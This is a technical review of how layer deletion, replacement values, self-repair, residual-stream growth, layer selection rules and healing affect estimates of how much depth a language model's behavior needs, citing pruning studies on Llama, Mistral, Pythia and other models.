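The shared increase in loss can also distort a depth score, the average layer index weighted by each layer's measured importance. Suppose that in a 32-layer model, deleting the first layer raises the loss by 10, the last by 4, and any other by 0.1. The depth score is 11.0. If a behavior also relies on layer 20, so that deleting that layer raises the loss by 1.1 instead, the score rises only to 11.5, which is in a part of the network that has no particular role in the behavior.

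Subtracting a fixed number of layers wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the number of layers needed to assemble words from their pieces depends on the prompt. In Llama 2 7B, a word split into six pieces takes about four more layers to assemble than a word split into two. A question about the capital of a country with a rare name that is split into many pieces could therefore seem to need more depth than the same question about France, even if the model retrieves both capitals in the same way.

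How many of the last layers a behavior needs depends on how the experimenter detects it. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues trained linear probes to pick the right answers to multiple-choice questions, and accuracy peaked between 25% and 75% of the depth. The same models kept improving through the last layers when read with the logit lens. An experimenter who needs the model to write its answer therefore has to keep the last layers, but they may not be needed to test whether the information is present.

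The sum also assumes that each layer has one function. If a layer both assembles words and begins to recall a fact, it belongs to both e and b, and deleting it can't separate the two.

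## Why a network tolerates a missing layer and how this distorts the estimate

Deleting a layer usually doesn't ruin a model, even though each layer received only the output of the full stack below it during training. Some of the reasons for this make a deleted layer look less used than it was, while other effects of deletion make a layer look more necessary than it is.

### Many paths through a residual network

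The oldest explanation comes from image recognition. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, described a residual network as a collection of paths. At each block, the signal can go through the block or around it. If two blocks f_1 and f_2 are linear, their combined output is

x + f_1(x) + f_2(x) + f_2(f_1(x))

The four terms are four paths: around both blocks, through the first only, through the second only, and through both. Each further block doubles the number of paths, so a network with 32 blocks has 2^32, or about 4.3 billion. Deleting one block removes the half of the paths that go through it. Deleting eight leaves only 1 path in 256, but that is still 2^24 paths, or almost 17 million.

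The expansion is exact only for linear blocks, because it requires f_2(x + f_1(x)) to equal f_2(x) + f_2(f_1(x)). Suppose x is 1, the first block adds −3, and the second adds its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The second block receives −2 and adds nothing, so the true output is −2. Summing the four paths separately gives 1 − 3 + 1 + 0 = −1. Normalization, attention and the feed-forward part all make a transformer layer nonlinear, so removing one layer changes the values of the paths that remain.

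Veit and colleagues tested the idea on a residual network with 54 blocks that classified small images. Deleting any layer of VGG, an older design with no connections that bypass its layers, reduced accuracy to chance. Deleting one block of the residual network made no noticeable difference, except at the few blocks that reduce the image's resolution. Deleting ten blocks left about 1 path in 1,000 and raised the error rate from 6% to around 20%. Deleting twenty severely reduced performance. Errors also rose smoothly as they shuffled more of the blocks.

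The number of paths can't explain why some layers matter more than others. Deleting any one layer of a language model removes exactly half of the paths, but only deleting the first reliably ruins the model. Path length is more useful, because deletions remove a larger share of long paths than of short ones. If d of n blocks are deleted, the share of paths through x blocks that survives is C(n−d, x) / C(n, x), where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x blocks from n. With eight of 32 blocks deleted, about 30% of the paths through four blocks survive, but only about 0.1% of those through sixteen. A behavior that depends on many layers in sequence should therefore suffer more from random deletions than one that depends on a few.

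### Self-repair

In language models, later layers can also make up for a missing contribution. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) measured this in a 32-layer, seven-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of".

They ran each prompt normally and recorded the direct effect of every attention and feed-forward part, meaning how much its output alone raised the score (logit) of the model's top token. They then replaced the output of one layer's attention part with its output on a different prompt, let all later layers recompute, and compared the direct effects of the later parts in the two runs.

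Without compensation, replacing a part would lower the token's score by at least that part's direct effect, but the score usually fell by less. In one example, the attention part of layer 20 contributed more after layer 18's was removed. Late feed-forward parts, which often lower the top token's score, also lowered it less. At middle layers, these responses restored about 70% of the lost score. At layer 23, a straight-line fit between the original direct effect and the compensation explained 92% of the variance.

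Compensation of this size can keep a deletion test from detecting a layer's contribution. Suppose the correct answer's logit is 0.5 above the next highest, and one layer contributes 1 logit to it. Deleting that layer would make the model answer incorrectly if nothing compensated. If later layers restore 70% of the lost contribution, the correct answer's logit falls by only 0.3 and remains the highest, so a test that records only whether answers are right or wrong would count the layer as unneeded.

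Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked at single attention heads on ordinary text, including a million tokens of the Pile for Pythia 1B. They define

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly between tokens. On some tokens it exceeded the head's direct effect, so the model did better without the head.

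Part of the compensation comes from the final normalization alone, without any other head or neuron responding. This step divides the residual stream by a factor S that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, which lowers the factor to S′ and multiplies every remaining contribution by S/S′. If the correct token has a logit of 15, the head has a direct effect of 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02, removing the head changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5, or −0.21. The 2% change in length therefore offsets more than half of the 0.5 loss. Across many layers, Rushing and Nanda found that normalization offset about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, although they treat this figure as a rough indication.

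Another mechanism is the loss of an opposing contribution. If an early component adds x to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7x, deleting the first also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. Rushing and Nanda traced much of this effect to small numbers of neurons, which differed from prompt to prompt.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this kind of opposition is the general explanation. They studied how four models judge statements true or false, and weakened by graded amounts the neurons that carry the verdict. Most of the later units changed their contribution in proportion to the loss, whereas a true backup would stay inactive until the loss reached some level and then switch on. Of 81 units, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those had already been opposing the signal. Normalization explained at most 4.5% of the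 response, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate, but the two studies measured different components on different text. Ahmad and colleagues also chose units whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the share of opposing units may not hold for a whole network.

Opposition also occurs between whole layers. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that adjacent layers add. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Mistral, the average cosine similarity was about −0.2. At that similarity, if the two vectors are equally long, the second cancels a fifth of the first. When Patrawala and colleagues changed the strength of a layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction. Deleting a layer should therefore also remove some of the correction that follows it, which would reduce the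 damage. This is an inference from their results that they did not test.

Self-repair may depend on model size. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) tested sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should end with "Mary". They removed attention heads that copy the right name until the answer had lost 0.5 logits of direct support. In Pythia 410M, the rest of the network made up for the whole loss, and the answer's lead ended about 0.05 logits above normal. In Pythia 12B, 0.38 of the 0.5 logits stayed lost. Much of the difference came from heads that suppress the predicted name. These heads took away about 1.1 logits in the small model and 0.2 in the large one, so the small model could recover more when they suppressed less. On this task, the same loss of direct support would therefore look harmless in the small model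 but not in the large one.

How much self-repair distorts an estimate depends on what the experimenter wants to know. An estimate of how many layers the behavior can do without should include the effect of compensation, because the remaining layers really do produce the behavior. But deletion undercounts the layers that produced the behavior in the intact model.

### Unfamiliar inputs

Deletion can also break a behavior that doesn't depend on anything the layer computed about the input. Suppose an entry of the residual stream holds 2. One layer adds 5 to it on every input, and the next layer outputs the entry minus 5, or zero if that is negative. With both layers, the output is 2. Without the first, the output is zero and the information in the entry is lost.

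Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish these two kinds of damage. They use "deletion" for the loss of information that the component carried about the input, and "spoofing" for the harm that its replacement does. The replacement can make the model treat the input as a different one, or it can produce a combination of signals that the model never encountered in training. This report uses the terms "lost information" and "disturbance" instead, to avoid confusion with deleting a layer. Rushing and Nanda similarly note that an intervention can create internal states that no input could produce.

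Removing a layer changes both the direction and the length of the residual stream. In most current models, each layer reads a normalized copy of the stream, so a change in length alone doesn't alter what the next layer computes, but it does alter how much that layer's output affects the stream. If the stream is half its usual length and the layer adds a vector of normal length, that vector turns the stream further than it would in the intact model. A change in direction remains after normalization and alters what the next layer computes. These disturbances to later layers are one reason why a failed deletion doesn't prove that a behavior needs the deleted layer, and why healing can restore the behavior.

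### Growth of the residual stream

Deleting an early layer should disturb the network most, because later layers change the residual stream less relative to its length. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a simple derivation. If every layer adds a vector of length 1 in an unrelated direction, the squared lengths add up, and the stream's length after L layers is about √L. The second layer adds a vector as long as the stream and turns it by 45 degrees. Layer 32 adds a vector of the same length to a stream of length 5.6 and turns it by only 10 degrees. To turn the stream as much as the second layer does, layer 32 would have to add a vector 5.6 times as long.

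This growth results from where the model normalizes. Most current language models are pre-normalized transformers (Pre-LN), which normalize each layer's input but not the sum to which the layer adds its output. Post-normalized transformers (Post-LN), such as BERT, normalize the sum after every addition, so its length doesn't build up.

Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, argue that this makes deep layers in Pre-LN models ineffective. For one part of a layer, the derivative of the output with respect to the input x is

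I + (∂f/∂LN) · (∂LN/∂x)

where I is the identity, f is the attention or feed-forward function, and LN is normalization. The last factor shrinks as the stream grows, because a fixed change to a longer vector alters its normalized copy less. The derivative then approaches I, so the layer mostly passes changes along without responding to them. The abstract describes the stream's variance as growing exponentially with depth, but the paper's lemma only places the growth between linear and exponential, and the argument that very deep layers become almost an identity map relies on the exponential case.

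Sun, Song and colleagues tested the role of normalization by training two 130-million-parameter models that differed only in where they normalized, then deleting layers one at a time. In the Pre-LN model, most layers after the first could be deleted with negligible loss on a set of science questions. In the Post-LN model, deleting early layers did little harm, and deleting deep layers did more. An experimenter who used these results to estimate the depth needed for the same questions would therefore draw opposite conclusions from the two models.

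The same contrast appeared in larger models. Removing a layer beyond about the 18th often had little effect in Pre-LN models such as Llama 2 and Qwen3, and the bigger models could lose more layers. If self-repair weakens with size, as it did in the Pythia comparison, it is unlikely to be the main reason for this tolerance. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) also found that layers were less effective in deeper models, in experiments that held width constant. *DepthBench* (2026) lists "Pre-LN dilution" as another name for the problem.

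A small change in direction is weak evidence that a layer does little. Sun, Song and colleagues measure angular distance, the angle between the stream at two points divided by 180 degrees, and note that nearly half of the layers in Qwen3 8B are less than 0.2 from the preceding one. But in the simple model where each layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to all the earlier ones, every layer from the third on would also fall below 0.2. A short vector can also change which of two tokens with close scores ranks higher.

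Their remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, multiplies the normalized input of layer ℓ by 1/√ℓ to slow the growth. They report lower training loss in models with up to seven billion parameters and attribute it to deeper layers contributing more. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2025) didn't find that deeper layers contributed more. With scaling, performance peaked earlier than in the ordinary model at both 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, and the depth score was lower at 1.7 billion. Slowing the stream's growth therefore doesn't guarantee that a model uses its late layers more.

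### What to put in the layer's place

Deleting a layer is the same as replacing its output with zeros. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for a component. Other replacements differ in how well they separate the effect of losing the layer's information from the effect of disturbing the rest of the network.

| Replacement for the layer's output | What it preserves | What the measured loss means |
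|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None of the output | Lost computation plus all of the disturbance |
| Its mean output | The part that is the same for every input | Loss of what varies with the input, plus some disturbance |
| Its output on another input | A realistic size and form | Lost information plus the effect of misleading information |
| An optimized constant | Whatever a single fixed vector can supply | The smallest loss that any fixed replacement allows |
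| A fitted linear map | Whatever a linear function of the layer's input can supply | Loss of nonlinear computation and of new information from other tokens |

Li and Janson compared the first four replacements for the attention heads and feed-forward parts of GPT-2 Small, on sentences like the one about Mary and John. They used gradient descent to find the optimized constant, the vector that kept the model's predictions closest to the original. For the median component, the loss with this constant was 11.1% of the loss with zeros, 33.0% of the loss with the mean, and 17.7% of the loss with outputs from other inputs. None of these replacements carries information about the current input, so the difference must come from disturbance. About 89% of the damage from zeros was avoidable for the typical component. Whole layers may behave differently, but a deletion experiment that uses zeros could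 overstate what a model loses.

The choice of replacement also affects which components look important. Li and Janson compared the component ranking from each replacement with one from a more careful method that swaps in outputs from nearly identical sentences with different names. The rank correlation was 0.91 for optimized constants, about 0.83 for both mean outputs and outputs from other inputs, and 0.59 for zeros.

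Ahmad and colleagues propose a scale that shows how setting an activation to zero can do more than remove its signal. The scale assigns +1 to a component's normal value on an input, −1 to its value on an input with the opposite answer, and 0 to the midpoint. If a neuron's activation is 4 for a true statement and 2 for the matching false one, setting it to 3 removes the signal. Setting it to 0 gives a score of −3, so the neuron signals "false" more strongly than it does for the false statement.

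In image-classifying networks, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that replacement with zeros was significantly less damaging than replacement with the mean. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found the reverse in a language model, where maintaining good performance required keeping more components when the others were replaced with zeros instead of the mean.

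The choice of replacement value matters most when an experiment tests whether a small set of components is sufficient by keeping that set and replacing everything else. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) compared zeros, means and outputs from other inputs. When these replaced the components that a prediction relied on, the results differed by at most seven percentage points. When those components were kept and all others replaced, the prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros and 3% with outputs from other inputs. Zeros can make a set look more sufficient than it is because they also remove everything that opposes the prediction.

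For estimating depth, replacing a layer's output with a constant vector has a practical advantage over replacing it with zeros. Adding a fixed vector requires no computation on the input, so the layer still counts as removed, but later layers receive activations closer to those they received in training. However, the vector can supply information the layer would normally compute. If an experimenter fits the vector, or takes the mean, only on questions about capitals, it may encode that the answer is a city. The experiment then wouldn't show whether the layer is needed to recognize the type of question.

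A fitted linear map, such as the tuned lens, goes further because its output depends on the current input. Kapl and colleagues fitted one from each layer's output to the vector that the final normalization receives, so a single map replaced all the remaining layers. If a behavior survives this, it didn't need the replaced layers for their nonlinear steps or for collecting more information from other tokens. Several linear maps in a row add no more depth than one, since B(Ax) = (BA)x. But fitting the map is a form of training, and as with healing, some of the ability may come from the fit.

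### Dropping layers during training

Some models learn to work with missing layers. In *Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout*, Fan, Grave and Joulin (2019) introduced LayerDrop, which skips each layer at random during training with probability p. With p = 0.2, a 16-layer model runs 12.8 layers on average. To prepare a model to run with r of its N layers, they suggest p = 1 − r/N, which is 0.5 for a model that will lose half its layers.

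Fan and colleagues trained models with LayerDrop, then removed layers at regular intervals without any fine-tuning. The shortened models did better than models of the same depth trained from scratch, while models trained without LayerDrop did poorly when shortened in the same way. LayerDrop didn't make the full model worse either. A 16-layer language model had a perplexity of 18.3 with LayerDrop and 18.7 without it.

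Randomly dropping layers during training became rare as models grew, but Elhoushi, Pretko and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Drop Dropout*, tested it in more than 2,400 training runs on models with up to 8.2 billion parameters. The average drop rate in training predicted how well a model later tolerated skipped layers. A simple version with a rate of 0.1 raised a small model's validation loss from 2.29 to 2.37, but with better settings, models matched or improved on the usual loss while using up to 25% less training computation. Elhoushi and colleagues recommend dropping deeper layers more often. During such training, late layers are missing more often than early ones, so the training schedule could make them look unimportant in a deletion profile.

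Models can tolerate layer deletion even if no layers were randomly dropped during training. Veit and colleagues found that random dropping made their image network only slightly more resilient. McGrath and colleagues observed self-repair in a language model trained without any form of dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, although other researchers had suggested that dropout causes self-repair.

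Suppose an experimenter deletes every other layer from two 16-layer models that predict text equally well, one trained with LayerDrop and one without. The first might still pass a test that the second fails, which would give an upper bound of eight layers for the first model only. The difference would come from the weights, since the task is the same. A failure is also easier to interpret in the LayerDrop model, because it was trained with missing layers and the failure is less likely to come from unfamiliar input.

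Training can also make a model less tolerant of missing layers. Kapl and colleagues compared an ordinary 1.7-billion-parameter model with models grown to the same depth from shallow ones by repeatedly inserting copies of their middle layers. The models had almost the same loss on held-out text, but skipping late layers hurt the grown models much more. Under the tuned lens, the ordinary model reached its final accuracy on one reasoning task by layer 18, while the grown models kept improving through the last layer.

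## Removing many layers, choosing them and repairing the model

Researchers find an upper bound on the depth a behavior needs by removing as many layers as they can while preserving the behavior. They can't test every combination of layers, so they need a rule for choosing which to remove, and they often repair the shortened model afterwards. Both the rule and the repair affect how many layers the behavior appears to need.

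### Choosing a block of layers

Gromov and colleagues removed one block of consecutive layers from each of seven models: three sizes of Llama 2, two of Qwen, Mistral 7B and Microsoft's Phi-2. Their procedure has four steps.

1. Choose n, the number of layers to remove.
2. For every possible starting layer ℓ, measure the angular distance between the input to layer ℓ and the input to layer ℓ+n, and average it over many texts.
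3. Remove the n layers that begin at the starting layer with the smallest distance, and pass the input of that block straight to the layer after it.
4. If necessary, heal the model.

The angular distance is

d = (1/π) · arccos( x(ℓ) · x(ℓ+n) / (‖x(ℓ)‖ ‖x(ℓ+n)‖) )

where the fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Gromov and colleagues take both vectors at the last token of a text, because only that position can draw on the whole text. The distance is 0 if the vectors point the same way, 0.5 if they are at right angles, and 1 if they point in opposite directions. For a cosine of 0.98, the angle is 0.200 radians, or about 11.5 degrees, and the distance is 0.064.

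The distance across a block can be much smaller than the sum of the distances across its layers. If each of eight layers turned the residual stream by 0.064, the total could range from almost zero, if the turns canceled, to 0.51, if they all went the same way. Measuring across the whole block accounts for any canceling. Removing only consecutive layers also makes the search easy, because an 80-layer model has only 41 blocks of 40 consecutive layers, compared with about 10²³ sets of any 40 layers. Gromov and colleagues expected scattered removals to work less well, because each gap would create another mismatch.

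For healing they used QLoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves memory by storing the original weights at 4-bit precision and keeping them frozen. It adds a trainable correction BA to a weight matrix W. B and A are thin matrices, and their shared inner dimension, the rank, limits how complex the correction can be. They applied these corrections only to the feed-forward parts and trained them for 5,000 steps.

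In most of the models, the smallest distances were between deep layers, but blocks that included the last layer had some of the largest. The growth of the residual stream could by itself produce small angles in late layers, so the pattern doesn't show that deep layers do less. It did suggest an even simpler rule of keeping the last layer and removing the n layers just before it. In a 32-layer model with n = 8, this rule removes layers 24 to 31, and no distances need to be measured.

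### Sudden and gradual losses

MMLU is a benchmark of four-option multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects. As Gromov and colleagues removed larger blocks, accuracy on MMLU stayed nearly flat and then fell abruptly to the level of guessing. The table converts the approximate thresholds into numbers of layers.

| Models | Share removed at the threshold | Layers remaining |
|---|---|---|
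| Llama 2 | 45 to 55% | 14 to 18 of 32, or 36 to 44 of 80 |
| Mistral 7B | 35% | 21 of 32 |
| Phi-2 | 25% | 24 of 32 |
| Qwen | 20% | 26 of 32, or 32 of 40 |

Healing improved accuracy modestly and moved the thresholds only slightly. The low threshold for Qwen may reflect the selection rule more than the model. Some early blocks in Qwen have unusually similar inputs and outputs, and Gromov and colleagues think this probably explains why its accuracy dropped earlier as layers were removed.

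Without healing, the loss on ordinary web text jumped to about the level of uniform guessing at roughly the same thresholds as accuracy. With healing, it rose slowly and steadily through those thresholds, and in Llama 2 70B this continued until at least 80% of the layers were gone. A healed model could therefore predict text reasonably well and still answer exam questions at chance. Gromov and colleagues leave open why healing removes the jump in the loss but not the one in accuracy.

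A steady rise in loss gives no natural cutoff for how many layers to remove. If the loss increases in proportion to the number of layers removed, an experimenter who accepts twice the increase can remove twice as many layers. The depth needed for predicting text then depends almost entirely on the pass mark, while for MMLU many different pass marks would give nearly the same depth.

Gromov and colleagues considered two explanations for why removing deep layers raises the loss long before it affects MMLU accuracy. Deep layers might matter for reasoning, or for writing answers that take many tokens. To test the second explanation, they had Llama 2 70B write out its reasoning on MMLU before answering. Accuracy again stayed fairly flat at first, although it had less room to fall, since the intact model scored only about 43% this way, compared with 69% when it answered directly. But scores on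 GSM8K and HellaSwag declined as soon as any layers were removed. Gromov and colleagues take this as initial evidence that deep layers are more important for reasoning than for recalling knowledge.

HellaSwag results are weak evidence for that conclusion. Evaluators usually score the benchmark by comparing the probabilities that the model gives to whole continuations, so generally worse next-token prediction could lower the score without any specific loss of reasoning. HellaSwag was also among the benchmarks whose scores fell less when other researchers skipped or reordered the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, so the early decline could depend on which layers the rule removed.

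### Layers that change little but matter a lot

*ShortGPT* (2024) introduced a similar measure for single layers, called Block Influence:

BI(ℓ) = 1 − average cosine between x(ℓ) and x(ℓ+1)

The method scores each layer as one minus the cosine similarity between its input and output, averaged over all tokens in a sample of text. A layer with an average similarity of 0.98 therefore scores 0.02. The method removes the layers with the lowest scores, and it kept up to about 90% of a model's performance while removing about 25% of its parameters.

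Block Influence and angular distance are both based on the assumption that a layer matters little if it barely changes the direction of the residual stream. Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, proved that this assumption can fail. For any labeled dataset without repeated inputs and any positive number ε, they construct a transformer that gets every answer right but gets every answer wrong when its lowest-scoring layer, which has a score of exactly ε, is removed.

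A simplified version of their construction needs only three entries in the residual stream. The model answers correctly if entry a is larger than entry b, and entry c has no effect on the answer. Layer 1 adds 100 to c. Layer 2 adds 1 to a. Layer 3 adds 100a to a and subtracts 100 from c.

| After | a | b | c | Score of the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0 | 1 | 0 | – |
| Layer 1 | 0 | 1 | 100 | 0.99 |
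| Layer 2 | 1 | 1 | 100 | 0.00005 |
| Layer 3 | 101 | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |

Layer 2 makes a tiny change to a long vector, but layer 3 amplifies it. Without layer 2, *a* stays at zero, layer 3 has nothing to amplify, and the answer is wrong. Layer 1 has a score of 0.99, but removing it leaves the answer unchanged because *a* still reaches 101. The score therefore understates the importance of layer 2 and overstates that of layer 1.

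A proof that such networks exist doesn't show that trained models resemble them. To find out, Hinostroza and colleagues removed layers from Pythia, Mistral and OLMo one at a time and measured accuracy on ten datasets. They define a layer's relevance as

relevance = 1 − (accuracy without the layer − chance) / (accuracy of the full model − chance)

and count the top of the fraction as zero if it is negative. If a model scores 70% on questions with four options, and 55% without a certain layer, the relevance of that layer is 1 − 30/45, or 0.33. A negative value means that the model does better without the layer.

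The correlation between the cosine-based score and the change in accuracy was −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo. It is negative because layers that turned the stream more tended to cause larger drops in accuracy when removed. Squaring these values shows that the score accounts for about 21% of the variation in Pythia, 5% in Mistral and 2% in OLMo.

These correlations leave out the first two and last two layers, which are easy to recognize as important, and including them would probably have made the score look better. For some datasets, the cosine was also averaged over long stretches of text, while accuracy depended only on the last token of each example. Hinostroza and colleagues report that the score gave a layer the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases, but with 28 layers, a random ranking would be wrong about 96% of the time. Their rate of substantial errors, 53.6%, is more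 informative.

Layer 16 of OLMo is the clearest case. It is among the least important layers by cosine, but removing it lowered accuracy by 66% on average and left the model guessing on the harder set of ARC science questions. Hinostroza and colleagues attribute this to the same kind of amplification as in their proof, although they did not trace how later layers use what layer 16 adds.

Relevance also varied by task. Removing layer 14 of OLMo reduced accuracy by about 41% on math problems but only about 1% on coding tasks. Without layer 23, Mistral did about 25% better on the math problems and 6% worse on the coding tasks. The cosine-based scores looked almost the same on every dataset, so they can't identify the layers that one behavior needs.

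Hinostroza and colleagues then repeated the HellaSwag experiment on Llama 3 8B. They repeatedly removed the layer with the lowest relevance on HellaSwag's training questions, measuring the remaining layers again each time. The intact model scored about 79%, and it still scored above 75% after losing seven of its 32 layers (22%). Removing blocks by angular distance caused an early drop like the one in Llama 2 70B, so the immediate decline on HellaSwag came at least partly from the choice of layers. Performance on GSM8K remained more fragile, falling little after two removals but more after that.

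Part of the improvement probably comes from choosing layers one at a time and measuring again after each removal, since this also made the drop on HellaSwag less abrupt when Hinostroza and colleagues used cosine similarity. In a separate comparison, they removed a quarter of Llama 3 8B step by step without healing. The choice of measure made little difference on HellaSwag, where accuracy was 71.5% with the accuracy-based measure and 69.5% with cosine similarity, but a large difference on MMLU, where accuracy was 63.0% and 44.1%. Removing a quarter of the model took an average of 4.6 hours with the accuracy-based measure, compared with about nine minutes with cosine similarity.

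### Choosing layers as a set

Many methods score layers separately and remove those with the lowest scores, which assumes that removing a set with a lower total score does less damage. *EvoPress* (Sieberling, Kuznedelev and colleagues, 2024) reports a counterexample in Llama 3 8B. Removing one set of components raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.5 to 188, but removing the same components and some others raised it only to 24.

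One possible reason is that some of the remaining layers were correcting for removed components. Whatever the cause, failure at one depth doesn't rule out success at a smaller depth, so an experimenter who removes layers until the first failure could miss a shorter model that works.

Removing one layer can also change how important another is. When Hinostroza and colleagues removed layer 23 of Mistral, layer 31 became less important for the math problems, perhaps because layer 31 had been compensating for harm that layer 23 did. Layer 17 became highly important after they removed several later layers. Removing the eight layers with the lowest initial importance scores left accuracy on these problems at 22%. When they recalculated the scores after each removal, they removed a different set of eight, which left accuracy at 44%.

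EvoPress compares whole sets of removals instead of adding up scores. It starts with one set and creates variants by restoring one removed component and removing another. It keeps the variant whose predictions are closest to the intact model's, measured by KL divergence, and repeats. The next table gives the perplexity of Mistral 7B on Wikipedia text after removing whole layers without healing. The intact model's perplexity is 4.8.

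| Layers removed (of 32) | Block with smallest angular distance | Lowest Block Influence | Least harmful when deleted alone | EvoPress search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 6.6 | 6.3 |
| 8 | 33.8 | 43.3 | 14.9 | 9.5 |
| 12 | 1,034 | 2,899 | 440 | 21.6 |
| 16 | 3,411 | 2,423 | 5,242 | 109 |

With four layers removed, all the methods give similar results. With twelve removed, the search does much better than the others, including the method that measures the damage from deleting each layer alone. Sieberling and colleagues found the same pattern when they removed random sets of layers from Llama 3 8B. The average damage from single deletions predicted the combined damage well for small sets but much less well for larger ones.

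The choice of method can therefore change the estimate of needed depth, even though Mistral's weights are the same. If the pass mark is a perplexity of 10, then among the removals in the table, the search shows that 24 layers are enough, while the other methods show only that 28 are.

Sieberling and colleagues also found that the best set of layers to remove wasn't simply the deepest ones. Their search often removed layers on both sides of the midpoint and kept the central ones. It never removed the first two layers but sometimes removed the last. Removing scattered layers therefore did less harm than Gromov and colleagues had expected. Several scoring methods rank deep layers as the most dispensable, but their agreement is weak evidence because they measure similar things and choose nearly the same layers.

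The search isn't guaranteed to find the smallest sufficient subset either. Sieberling and colleagues proved that it reaches the best solution quickly if layers contribute independently to the total, but their results show that they don't. They could check the search against the true optimum in one restricted case, where they removed six of the 16 adjacent pairs of layers in Llama 3 8B. They tested all 8,008 combinations, and the search found the best one after evaluating only 56 models. Without the restriction to pairs, there are about 226 million ways to remove 12 of the 32 layers.

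Every pruning threshold is therefore an upper bound on needed depth. After the healing that Gromov and colleagues used, Mistral 7B cut to about 21 layers answers MMLU questions nearly as well as the full model, so it needs at most about that many. A better choice of layers could lower this number. Searching separately for each question could lower it further, because the same layers would no longer have to work for the whole benchmark.

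However, a simple selection rule can outperform elaborate ones. Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reassessing Layer Pruning in LLMs*, compared seven selection rules on four models. They removed about a quarter of each model's layers and then fine-tuned it on instructions and answers. Removing the last layers, including the very last one, gave the best average results, though the best rule for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct depended on the benchmark.

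| Layers removed | MMLU | HellaSwag | Average of eight benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.9% | 59.1% | 63.0% |
| Last eight | 63.4% | 40.1% | 52.7% |
| Eight least harmful when deleted alone | 33.7% | 49.3% | 47.7% |
| Eight with lowest Block Influence | 24.2% | 42.0% | 40.8% |

Removing the last eight layers preserved the MMLU score but lowered the HellaSwag score by 19 points. Removing the layers whose individual removal raised perplexity least preserved more of the HellaSwag score but brought MMLU close to guessing. Two experimenters who each used only one of these rules could reach opposite conclusions about which benchmark needs more layers. The comparison may underrate Block Influence, because Lu and colleagues calculated it from only ten short samples of text. They did not include a method that searches over whole sets of layers, such as EvoPress.

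### What healing changes

Choosing layers by their effect on a task is a mild form of fitting, because the experimenter uses the task's own questions to decide which layers to keep. There are only about 10.5 million ways to remove eight of 32 layers, so the choice carries at most about 23 bits of information. Healing can allow far more fitting. Lu and colleagues trained 15.7 million parameters when they repaired Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with LoRA.

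If a healed model with 24 layers does the task, then 24 layers can be made to do it, but the original model may have used more.

The strongest evidence for this distinction comes from removing layers at random. Hinostroza and colleagues fine-tuned each shortened model for up to ten passes through the data and scored it on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. When they removed a quarter of the layers, the healed models scored 60.5 with layers chosen by accuracy and 59.6 with layers chosen by cosine similarity, and a random choice was competitive with both. If almost any 24 layers are enough after healing, the success of one particular set is weak evidence of which layers the original model used. The choice mattered more when they removed half the layers, with scores of 42.2 for the accuracy-based choice, 31.2 for cosine similarity and 20.5 for a random choice.

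Lu and colleagues had much less success with random removal. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct averaged only 31% on their benchmarks after losing eight random layers and being healed. They healed it with only two passes through the training data and a low learning rate. Hinostroza and colleagues trained for longer, so "after healing" can describe repairs of very different strength. They also reported the pass that scored best on the test questions, which favors the healed models.

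The repair method affects the result even when the same layers remain. After removing the last eight layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Lu and colleagues reached an average of 52.7% with LoRA, which makes small corrections throughout the model, and 58.1% by fully retraining only the output matrix and the last three remaining layers. Fine-tuning the intact model with these methods gave averages of 63.5% and 63.4%, so the difference arose only in the repair. With a pass mark of 55%, the remaining 24 layers would be sufficient only with the second method.

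The training text had an even larger effect. With the output matrix and last three layers retrained in each case, the average score was 59.8% after healing on one set of instructions, 58.1% on another, and 41.7% on MMLU's own training questions. Healing on the MMLU questions reduced the HellaSwag score to 27%, close to guessing, and didn't give the best score on MMLU. When a model still fails after healing, the cause may therefore be the repair rather than the deleted layers.

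Lu and colleagues remove a model's last layers, then retrain the output matrix and the last three remaining layers. In the 2026 version of their paper, they add a theoretical analysis and report that this method outperforms earlier pruning methods by 5.6 to 17.3% on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and by 4.3 to 9.6% on Llama 3 70B. The results are good evidence that a shorter model can perform well, but the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of choosing the right layers from the benefit of a stronger repair.

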